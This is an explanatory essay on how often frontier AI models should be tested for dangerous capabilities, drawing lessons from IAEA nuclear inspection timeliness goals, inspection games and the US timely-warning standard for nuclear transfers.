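# How often frontier AI models should be tested, given the time needed to respond

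## Why the interval between tests matters

AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to carry out cyberattacks. Each test shows what a model could do that day. If the model gains a dangerous capability a day later, no one notices until the next test, which leaves people less time to prepare for it. How often to test therefore depends partly on how long it takes to respond.

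The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and thinks the science is still too immature for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The results of an evaluation also become outdated over time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, says that ad hoc evaluations are relatively easy to set up but may be followed by long gaps, during which a developer's internal systems and practices can change substantially.

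### Thresholds and the promises that depend on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached, whether or not it has been released. Unreleased models count because thieves can steal them too. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) adds that most frontier models are large language models and that developers often train them on a very large scale.

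A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. The methods vary widely, even within one subject. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for biological risk. Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers to a public set of biology questions.

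Results like these need to be compared with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or government says further safeguards are needed. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help is measured against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

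OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to apply security controls while the model is still in development. A promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a capability threshold is called a threshold commitment, or an if-then commitment. Such promises are common in the industry. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine gave conditions for halting deployment.

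These if-then commitments depend on testing, because a company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold can act only once it knows the model has crossed it. Two companies with identical thresholds and safeguards could still offer very different protection if one tests every month and the other once a year.

### Three durations

Whether an interval is short enough depends on three lengths of time, which are easy to run together.

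The detection interval is the time between one check and the next, during which a change can go unnoticed. The response time runs from a finding until the measure taken in response is in force. With OpenAI's "High" threshold, that would include the time needed to put adequate safeguards in place. The time before harm becomes possible is counted from when the capability appears. Someone who wants to misuse a model still has to get access to it, learn what it can do and carry out the rest of the plan. Part of that time has already passed when a test finds the capability, and the rest is the response window, the time in which acting can still help.

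Suppose a neighbour looks after an empty house with a full freezer. If the freezer breaks down, the food thaws in two days, and a repair takes one day. A neighbour who checks every Sunday is regular but will usually discover a breakdown after the food has spoiled. Checking every 36 hours catches any breakdown while the food is still frozen, but in the worst case leaves only 12 hours for a 24-hour repair. Daily checks leave at least 24 hours, which is just enough.

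The 36-hour schedule detects the problem, but possibly too late to save the food. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, criticizes Google DeepMind on similar grounds. The company commits to evaluate a model at its first external deployment and again if it shows meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The reviewers argue that testing should not wait until someone notices a jump in capabilities or performance, because by then the jump may be larger than the company's safeguards are prepared for.

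The neighbour can easily find out how long frozen food keeps, but nobody can look up how much time would pass between the appearance of a dangerous capability and its first serious misuse.

### Why nuclear inspection is a natural comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN-linked body that checks whether states are using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its three main tasks as developing standards for safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting nuclear research and the sharing of its benefits. States declare what nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count and measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras.

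The agency faces the same basic problem as an AI evaluator. Its inspectors come at intervals, and a state could divert material just after they leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify rules on AI hardware, describes physical inspection as the method with the strongest precedent, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Someone therefore has to decide how long to leave between inspections.

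*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects often enough, by its own estimate, to catch a diversion of nuclear material before the state could finish a weapon. That usually means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and the agency adds inspections at random times. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, notes that the agency schedules routine inspections in advance rather than mainly in response to anomalies. Their frequency and intensity depend on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through it.

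When an inspection interval is based on an estimate of how fast a state could build a weapon, outsiders can dispute the estimate, and if it is wrong, the interval is wrong too. A promise to test an AI model every so many months, with no reason given for the interval, leaves outsiders with no estimate to examine.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Much of the public argument about the IAEA and AI concerns the institution itself. Belfield dates the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed versions of it. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in stages, from joint testing by national AI safety institutes to trial inspections of data centres.

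The idea has since moved into diplomacy. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Days later, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The last of these functions is a threshold commitment between governments, and it too would depend on a test showing that a threshold had been crossed.

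Critics object that states do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons when the IAEA began in 1957. Belfield replies that the key states already agree that frontier AI could pose serious national security problems, and that evaluations will provide evidence where they still disagree. So far that agreement has not produced a common institution. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the September 2026 statement, but that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement of his own.

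Another objection is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for the process of making it, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and specialised chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield also disputes the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Baker gives a more mixed record. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires non-nuclear states to accept inspection. But older IAEA safeguards, designed for declared sites, repeatedly missed secret facilities elsewhere.

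A further objection, which controls on chips do not remove, is that AI evaluators can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material. AI evaluators have no equivalent. After a clean nuclear inspection, the agency can start counting from that day with some confidence, and intact seals let it conclude that the material inside is still there. A model may already have the capability when an AI evaluation comes back clean, in which case part of the time available to respond has gone before the next interval begins.

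In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, who favours such an agency, writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and yet "bombs are still falling". A credible finding did not settle how states would respond, and more frequent inspections would not have helped with that.

### What researchers have borrowed from the nuclear case

The most systematic account of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for studies that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory.

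Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups. Some look at the early history of nuclear technology, including the failed 1946 plan to put it under international control. Others study strategy between rival powers, for instance by adapting deterrence theory. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements, usually with the IAEA and the arms control treaties as models, and verification is a dominant theme in this group. The rest compare AI regulation with the domestic regulation of nuclear power and other hazardous industries. So the comparisons mostly concern what kind of body should oversee AI, what a treaty might restrict and whether anyone could check compliance.

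Hatz records the objection to an "IAEA for AI" that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Hatz also reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project and concluded that secrecy would not keep rivals far behind. Developers who put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI would therefore have very little time left to do it. Ord's argument is also about response time, but it concerns research rather than inspection.

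The review does not discuss how often inspectors should visit or evaluators should test. Hatz never says that the 43 works ignore the matter, and at least one of them, the Baker study cited above for its account of IAEA inspection frequency, addresses it. An appendix to that study applies the reasoning to AI by estimating the cost of inspecting chips under a treaty on large-scale AI training.

Baker's formula includes the number of times a year that examinations must take place. Suppose a serious violation would take 100,000 chips running for a year, out of 2.5 billion in the world. Inspectors would then have to examine about 58,000 randomly chosen chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. If a violation needed only 10,000 chips, they would have to examine about 580,000. Both totals assume one round of examinations a year, which is also how long the violation would take. This is close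 to the IAEA's approach, but the inspectors are looking for misused hardware. One of Baker's example rules would stop the training of a model whose offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on a benchmark, but the inspection estimate covers only the chips, not the benchmark.

Work published since the review covers the IAEA's routines in more detail. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use with AI. One lets a state that must report formally to the agency once a year choose to report quarterly or monthly, so that the agency can follow up sooner. Krawec suggests a voluntary scheme for AI developers that would cover such things as incident reports and the results of adversarial testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* addresses the timing of AI tests more directly. It warns that a predictable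 schedule gives a developer time to prepare for the evaluators, for example by curating documents, and cites the IAEA's unannounced inspections as a precedent for arriving without notice.

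## How nuclear inspectors turn conversion time into inspection frequency

The IAEA inspects most countries under agreements that follow a template from the early 1970s. The template's stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define "timely" or "significant". Inspectors need a number for both to decide when to return to a reactor.

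*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes how the agency made this objective workable. Inspectors had to be able to detect, in time, the removal of one significant quantity of material from a single facility. For each type of facility, the agency then considered every plausible way of removing that much material and how an operator might hide the loss.

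The numbers came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts from member states that the IAEA's Director General set up in 1975. Its former chairman Carlson recalls in *SAGSI* that one of its first tasks was to put figures on the template's phrases. The group submitted its estimates in 1977. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

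The IAEA kept the group's provisional goals for timely detection for 40 years with a single modification, according to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* by Larrimore, a retired IAEA official. The reasoning behind the goals is harder to examine because SAGSI's reports are confidential. Carlson writes that the agency does not share them even with its member states.

### The figures

The IAEA first classifies the material and looks up its significant quantity. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, and schedules inspections to meet that goal. The quantities and conversion times below come from the current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The detection goals come from the 2001 edition, which gives the same quantities and conversion times.

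| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
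| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Suppose, for example, that a country has one nuclear power reactor and no other nuclear plant. The used fuel that comes out of the reactor, called spent fuel, contains plutonium.

### Classifying the material and taking its significant quantity

The agency sorts nuclear material by how much work it would take to turn it into a bomb. Direct-use material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), needs no further enrichment. If it still contains radioactive by-products from a reactor, it is called irradiated, and the agency puts it in a separate category because someone would have to remove the by-products first. All other nuclear material, such as natural uranium and the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, is indirect-use material.

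A fuel assembly, which is a bundle of fuel rods, changes category in the reactor. It arrives at the example reactor as low-enriched uranium, which is indirect-use material with a timeliness goal of one year. Part of the uranium then turns into plutonium, so the assembly comes out as irradiated direct-use material, with a goal of three months.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It allows for the material a state would lose during processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For plutonium it is 8 kg, whether the plutonium is pure metal or still inside spent fuel.

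According to Cochran, typical spent fuel from a light-water reactor, the most common kind, is about 1% plutonium, so roughly 800 kg of fuel would contain 8 kg of plutonium. Cochran also cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study in which one fuel assembly yields about 5 kg of plutonium. Since two assemblies would yield more than 8 kg, inspectors at the example reactor have to notice if two are missing.

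The 8 kg figure is disputed. Cochran, drawing on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the significant quantities for direct-use material should be about eight times smaller. For plutonium that would be around 1 kg, so a single spent fuel assembly would contain several significant quantities. Cochran adds that much smaller quantities could also change the conversion times. The IAEA has not adopted the proposal, and its 2022 figure is still 8 kg.

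### Estimating conversion time

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The estimates are rough, and the agency gives them as an "order of" days, weeks or months. They also depend on several assumptions, which the IAEA spells out in its current glossary:

- The state already has all the plants it needs to convert the material and manufacture the components.
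- It has tested the processes, for instance by making dummy components from a substitute material.
- It has built, assembled and tested the parts of the bomb that contain no nuclear material.

The estimates leave out the time to transport the diverted material to the conversion plant, assemble the bomb and do anything after that. Both the assumptions and the omissions make conversion time shorter than the time a state would need to go from a decision to a working weapon. The IAEA intends this, and explains in the 2001 edition that it imagines a state planning the whole sequence to finish at least one bomb with as little risk of discovery as possible. Such a state would leave the diversion until everything else was ready.

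Cochran checks the estimate of 7–10 days for metal against the Hiroshima bomb. By mid-July 1945, the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had produced only slightly more highly enriched uranium than the bomb contained, so the last of the metal must have reached the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos around then. The final components left by plane on 26 July, and Cochran concludes that Los Alamos made them in nine days or less. The non-nuclear parts were ready by then, as the IAEA assumes. A single case is thin evidence, but it fits the estimate well.

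The assumption that the plants exist matters much more for spent fuel. The state has to separate the plutonium from the rest of the fuel (reprocessing), which requires a specially shielded plant because the fuel is so radioactive. The Oak Ridge study estimated that a state could build and start running a small, crude reprocessing plant in four to six months, and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months therefore fits a country that has secretly built the plant in advance, but is too short for one that starts building on the day it removes the fuel.

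Cochran argues that some countries could convert material faster. A state with a declared reprocessing plant could take plutonium that the plant has already separated, so the conversion time should be one to three weeks, as for other unirradiated compounds. Cochran argues similarly that a state with an enrichment plant might need only weeks to months to convert low-enriched uranium. Conversion time therefore depends partly on what other facilities a country has, which the IAEA's original procedure did not take into account.

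### Setting the timeliness goal

The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. In 2001 the agency wrote that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. Conversion times are given as ranges, and the goals are at the top of the range or above it. The goals for spent fuel (three months) and low-enriched uranium (one year) match the longest estimates for converting them. The goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium is one month, although the agency expects conversion to take only 7–10 days for metal and no more than about three weeks even for impure compounds.

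This matters most if a state diverts material the day after inspectors leave. At the example reactor, they would return three months later. A state that needed three months to make the components would only just have finished them by then, while one that needed a month would already have had them for two months. With plutonium metal and monthly inspections, a state could finish about three weeks before the next visit.

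Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for converting metal but is puzzled that the corresponding detection goal is a month. Cochran recommends setting every goal at the lower end of the range of conversion times, and also objects that a diversion detected on time could still leave governments too little time to stop it. The published sources do not explain why the agency chose the upper ends of the ranges.

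### Scheduling the inspections

A state could remove material all at once or little by little. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if the state takes a significant quantity in a single action. Taking less can also count as abrupt if it is a large share of what the facility has declared. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, which is the time between two full inventories and is usually about a year.

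The agency's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that no significant quantity has disappeared over the material balance period, and that the facility has not secretly produced or separated any direct-use material. They do this mainly by checking the full inventory. To meet the timeliness component, they must be able to conclude that no abrupt diversion of a significant quantity took place during the year, which requires interim inspections between the full inventory checks.

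For the example reactor, a three-month goal means four visits a year, one to verify the inventory and three for interim inspections. The work is relatively simple because fuel assemblies are large and individually identifiable. Inspectors can count them, identify them, measure them without damaging them and check that no one has taken them apart.

A reprocessing plant is much harder to inspect, because the plutonium is in liquids and powders that no one can measure exactly. Cochran puts the discrepancy between the plant's books and its measured inventory at 0.5–1% of the material it processes. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would process about 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy could be 4–8 kg, and 8 kg is a significant quantity. Cochran calculates that in a commercial plant ten times larger, a state could divert a significant quantity in about a month without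 detection. More frequent inspections would not make the measurements more precise.

The agreements also limit how often inspectors may visit. The IAEA must keep the number of routine inspections to the minimum it needs to work effectively. If a facility holds or processes no more than five "effective kilograms" a year, the agency may make only one routine inspection a year. An effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium, or an amount of uranium that increases as enrichment falls. For a reactor, the maximum is 50 person-days of inspection a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector.

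Inspectors may still miss a timeliness goal. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. In 2017, the think tank FDD observed that the IAEA's guidelines still required inspectors to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the agency's annual safeguards report no longer showed whether they had.

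### The cost of interim inspections and the case for relaxing the goals

Most visits to the example reactor are for timeliness, and the same was true of the agency's spending. In 1997, the direct cost of interim inspections for all purposes, including timeliness, was two and a half times that of verifying physical inventories, according to Bragin, Carlson and colleagues, who worked for Australia's safeguards authorities.

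Bragin and colleagues argued that the agency had never meant the goals to be applied mechanically and should consider other factors when deciding how often to inspect. A facility might need fewer visits if its inventory was modest and consisted of separate items that inspectors could count. Cameras and sensors that report remotely could show when an interim inspection was necessary, so the agency would not have to rely on a fixed interval.

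The intervals were fixed partly because the IAEA treated states alike. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report to its governing board, the agency explains that under its older inspection criteria it assumed any state might have everything it needed to make a bomb. Similar facilities therefore received similar inspections wherever they were. Carlson writes that this concentrated inspections in the countries with the largest nuclear industries and left too little attention for areas of high proliferation risk. Inspectors had meanwhile failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991.

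The agency responded by looking for undeclared material and activities as well as checking declared ones. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has such a protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It can then apply integrated safeguards, which combine the old and new measures and allow fewer inspections at some declared facilities.

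In *Examining Inspection Frequency under the State-Level Concept*, Jarman, Schanfein and Otto (2018) explain why this can justify longer intervals. The agency had set its timeliness goals on the assumption that hidden plants might exist. If it is confident that there are none, a state would need to acquire the missing capability before it could use the diverted material, and inspectors would have more time. They propose basing the goals on the time a state would need to acquire the material and the time it would need to acquire and use the means to make a weapon from it. They also stress that the agency has to consider how thorough each inspection is as well as how often it inspects.

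Larrimore mentions one change to the 1977 goals, and it follows this logic. Under integrated safeguards, the agency extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year because it assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. If the example country received the broader conclusion, the agency would no longer need three interim inspections a year there to meet the goal. Its judgement about the rest of the country would have changed, but the fuel, the 8 kg and the published conversion time of one to three months would be the same.

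Since 2004 the IAEA has used the term "state-level concept" for a more general version of this approach. Its analysts identify every technically plausible path by which a particular state could acquire material for a bomb, decide which paths matter most, and choose measures to cover each step. In 2013 the agency gave the example of a state that, like the one here, has only a reactor. That state could divert spent fuel and process it at an undeclared plant, so the agency would look for signs of reprocessing, for instance by visiting research institutes, taking environmental samples there and studying the country's research activities. By 2013 it was applying individual approaches of this kind to 53 states.

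The longer interval is safe only if this search works. Carlson concedes that a conclusion about the absence of undeclared activities can never be as definitive as the verification of a declared inventory. Larrimore points out that it is also unclear how often the agency should search. For spent fuel, the agency can start from a quantity and a conversion time, but Larrimore asks what the equivalent could be for undeclared activities.

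### How the meaning of detection time changed

In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between the diversion of a given amount of material and the agency detecting it. The agency tied this limit to conversion time, but allowed a longer one for a state it had judged free of undeclared nuclear activity.

In 2022 the IAEA defined detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step in an acquisition path, for example the time from the diversion until the end of the path. This definition applies to more than the removal of declared material. In the reactor example, inspectors could also detect the secret processing of the fuel. The agency still uses detection time to plan how often to carry out its activities, but the definition no longer states that detection time should roughly equal conversion time.

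The newer definition suits a system that differs between states, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare a one-month goal with the published conversion times, but to check an estimate for a particular acquisition path, an outsider would need to know how the IAEA analysed that state. The agency describes its approaches for individual states as internal documents.

### Random and short-notice visits

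A state that knows when inspectors will come can hide a diversion by "borrowing" material from another facility in the country before the inspection to replace what is missing. Inspectors then count the same material twice, once at each facility. The agency can counter this by inspecting both facilities at about the same time, or by arriving when neither expects it.

The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice. The IAEA distinguishes short-notice inspections from random ones, whose dates it chooses by chance. It combines the two at plants that make nuclear fuel. There, the operator regularly enters operating data into a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, before knowing whether inspectors will come. Inspectors can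 then compare the plant with a record the operator has already committed to.

Carlson reports that SAGSI reviewed the IAEA's criteria in 2003–04 and recommended randomised inspections as another way to achieve timeliness. It later suggested studying "infrequent intensive verification", in which occasional, unpredictable and thorough inspections would replace some routine ones. The agency can now also express a target as the probability of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within a given period. Inspectors can meet such a target without visiting at fixed intervals.

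### What inspection games show about timing

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side has to allow for what the other will do, can help answer whether random inspection dates shorten the time to detection. Researchers including Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty have analysed nuclear inspections this way. In their "inspection games" about timeliness, the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible, while the state wants to delay detection for as long as possible.

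Suppose inspectors verify the inventory at the end of each year and make one interim visit, and that any visit after a diversion reveals it. If the interim visit is always at the end of June, a state that diverts material on 1 January or just after the June visit has about six months before inspectors notice. No other fixed date is better for the inspectors, because moving the visit lengthens one of the two gaps.

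In 1982, Harvey Diamond solved a version of this problem in which the inspectors choose the date at random and the state has to decide when to act without knowing the date or seeing the visit. If *t* is the fraction of the year that has passed, the inspectors should choose their date with a probability density of 1/(1 − *t*), from the start of the year until *t* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. They should never come after that, because the annual inventory check is near enough. With this rule, a state that acts before the cut-off remains undetected for an average of 1/*e* of a year, or about 4.4 months. A state that acts later has less time.

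Random timing thus reduces the average delay from six months to 4.4 without any extra visits, but it lengthens the worst case. If the state acts on 1 January and the inspectors draw the latest possible date, they will not discover the diversion for about 7.6 months. A random schedule is better if the aim is to reduce the expected delay, but a fixed one is better if no delay may exceed six months.

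The advantage also depends on whether the state can watch the inspections and react to them, as it can in the game analysed in *Playing for Time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005). In the simple example above, a state that has seen the interim visit knows that no one will return before the end of the year. It can toss a coin on 1 January and either divert the material at once or wait until the visit is over. If the visit comes after three months, these choices give it three or nine months before the next inspection. If the visit comes after eight months, they give it eight or four. The average is six months whatever date the inspectors draw, so they gain nothing by choosing it at random.

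The coin toss works because the state knows that the inspectors have only one interim visit. If they might return unannounced the following week, waiting for them to leave is no longer safe. The example also assumes that every visit detects every earlier diversion, but real inspections don't. In 2001, when planning how many items to measure, the agency aimed for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted a high probability and 20% where it accepted a low one.

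## Whether nuclear warnings leave time to act

After inspectors detect a diversion, they still have to confirm and report it, and governments have to agree on a response and carry it out. The IAEA's timeliness goals allow no time for these steps. The agency sets the goals based on conversion time, which depends on how fast the violator can work, without estimating how fast other governments can respond.

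Greenberg (2019) explains in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* that the IAEA aims for timely detection and does not see timely warning as its job. Timely detection means detecting a diversion within the conversion time of the material.

### Cochran's case against the one-month goal

Cochran finds the one-month goal for plutonium metal too long, because conversion takes only 7–10 days. Cochran also finds it too short for a response, arguing that within a month the IAEA's staff could not prepare a report for the agency's Board of Governors and the Board could not report to the UN Security Council, let alone apply diplomatic pressure.

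More frequent inspections would help only with the first problem. Even if a camera revealed the loss of the metal within an hour, governments would have at most ten days to act.

In *Testimony* before a committee of Congress, the law professor Milhollin (1988) made a similar point about plutonium oxide, which a state could turn into a weapon in one to three weeks. Milhollin said that the IAEA had designed its system to detect a diversion within that time but not to report it that quickly, and that it took months to evaluate a discrepancy and tell anyone about it.

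One cause of delay is doubt about whether anything is missing, since a reprocessing plant's books rarely match its inventory. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) explains that inspectors who report a diversion at once may be raising a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss the deadline. Sometimes the only way to be sure is to take the equipment apart and clean out the plutonium stuck to it. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the paper puts the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. That figure assumes a 95% chance of detection and a 5% rate of false alarms.

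Cochran would shorten the detection goals but does not expect this to give enough warning, so he also wants to lengthen conversion times. He would bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from running enrichment plants or sizeable reprocessing plants. A state that wanted a bomb would then have to start from spent fuel or low-enriched uranium and first build a reprocessing or enrichment plant. This would demand a lot of a country like Japan, which has invested heavily in reprocessing for its power industry.

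### Whether the risk of detection is enough

The IAEA's standard agreement contains a possible reply to Cochran. Besides timely detection, its objective includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A state that expects to be caught may never start, in which case it matters less whether governments could have stopped it in time. The prospect of years of sanctions might be enough to deter a state, even if they would begin only after it had built a bomb.

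The goals were also planning guidelines, not requirements, so a goal longer than the conversion time does not mean the agency failed at its task. But it still gives governments no extra time to act.

The argument from deterrence is more substantial, but it depends on what the state expects to happen once it is caught. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001) reassesses Iklé's 1961 article on this problem in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. If the injured country only restores the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, a state that cheats gains when it escapes detection and is no worse off than before when it is caught. To deter such a state, Iklé thought, others must be visibly ready to go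 further, even if this means higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

That readiness is often missing. Roberts observes that a violation may pose little threat to most parties to a treaty. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Many governments also distrusted American evidence of violations, though Roberts suspects that some found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to support sanctions. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, called enforcement the main weakness of the nonproliferation system.

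It is hard to tell how often inspections have deterred states from cheating, because a state that decides not to cheat leaves nothing to detect. Few states have tried to build a bomb from material under inspection. Inspections may have deterred the others, but those states may also never have wanted a bomb, or may have preferred to use secret plants.

### The American standard of timely warning

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 takes the time needed to respond into account. Among other things, it requires other countries to get American consent before they reprocess nuclear fuel from the United States or bring home the plutonium from such fuel that someone else has reprocessed. In the more sensitive cases, such as sending more than 500 grams of plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons, the Secretaries of Energy and State must first judge that the reprocessing or transfer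 will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

In making that judgement, they must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive. The clause is now in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Subsequent arrangements*.

Congress did not specify how far in advance. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion by Congress's auditors, gives an analysis by Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, one of the law's main sponsors. Weiss distinguished four intervals:

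- Detection time runs from the diversion until the safeguards reveal it. If intelligence predicts the diversion, the interval runs from the prediction instead.
- Conversion time is how long the country needs to turn the material into an explosive device.
- Warning time runs from the moment the United States learns of the diversion until the country could have the device.
- Reaction time is how long it takes to put together a diplomatic response that would stop the country.

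Warning time is conversion time minus detection time, and a warning is timely if warning time is longer than reaction time. In the nuclear case, the response window is the warning time and the response time is the reaction time.

Suppose a country needs three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into a weapon, and inspectors discover the diversion after one week. The IAEA would count this as timely detection, with two weeks left. But if an effective diplomatic response takes two months, the warning is not timely by Weiss's definition. Even instant detection would not be timely, because the response takes longer than the conversion.

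Members of Congress understood this when they wrote the law. In 1977 a House committee concluded that ordinary reprocessing could not meet the standard because it would leave at most a few days or weeks of warning. The committee wanted at least roughly as much warning as there would be if a country stored its spent fuel under inspection and had no reprocessing plant.

The Carter administration objected that a strict standard could rule out reprocessing altogether and jeopardise negotiations with other countries. Congress compromised by making timely warning the most important factor in a wider judgement about risk. A Senate committee explained that officials could approve a request without timely warning if they had a strong combination of other reasons, such as the country's commitment to nonproliferation or the stability of its government.

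### Whether political factors count as warning

The first test came in 1985, when the Reagan administration allowed Switzerland and Japan to receive plutonium from fuel that France had reprocessed for them. In its reports to Congress, the administration called timely warning the foremost factor, but said little about it beyond stating its belief that effective IAEA safeguards were in place. Glenn complained that officials had relied on the countries' political record rather than on how fast they could build a bomb.

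By the time GAO examined the dispute, both sides accepted that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time was partly political, but they disagreed about detection time. The administration argued that the United States would probably learn of a friendly and open country's planned diversion before it happened, so warning would start before the material left the plant. If officials found out two months ahead and conversion took three weeks, they would have almost three months to respond.

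The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, thought Congress meant timely warning to be essentially technical. It thought friendship and political stability belonged only in the wider judgement about risk. Greenberg's legal argument for keeping the two questions apart is that Congress would have had no reason to mention timely warning separately if the same political factors decided both.

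GAO took the middle position that officials could consider political factors, but only where these changed how early the United States would find out. Officials still had to work out how quickly the other country could make a weapon, and their reports on the Swiss and Japanese transfers showed no sign that they had.

Milhollin doubted that political signs would give usable warning even if they came early. Under a new agreement proposed with Japan, the United States could not demand its plutonium back because Japan had become less democratic or had left the alliance. It would have to wait until Japan breached the agreement, for example by diverting the plutonium, and by then the warning would no longer be early. This objection is strongest for measures that need a legal basis, since a government that sees the signs early can still start talks or prepare sanctions.

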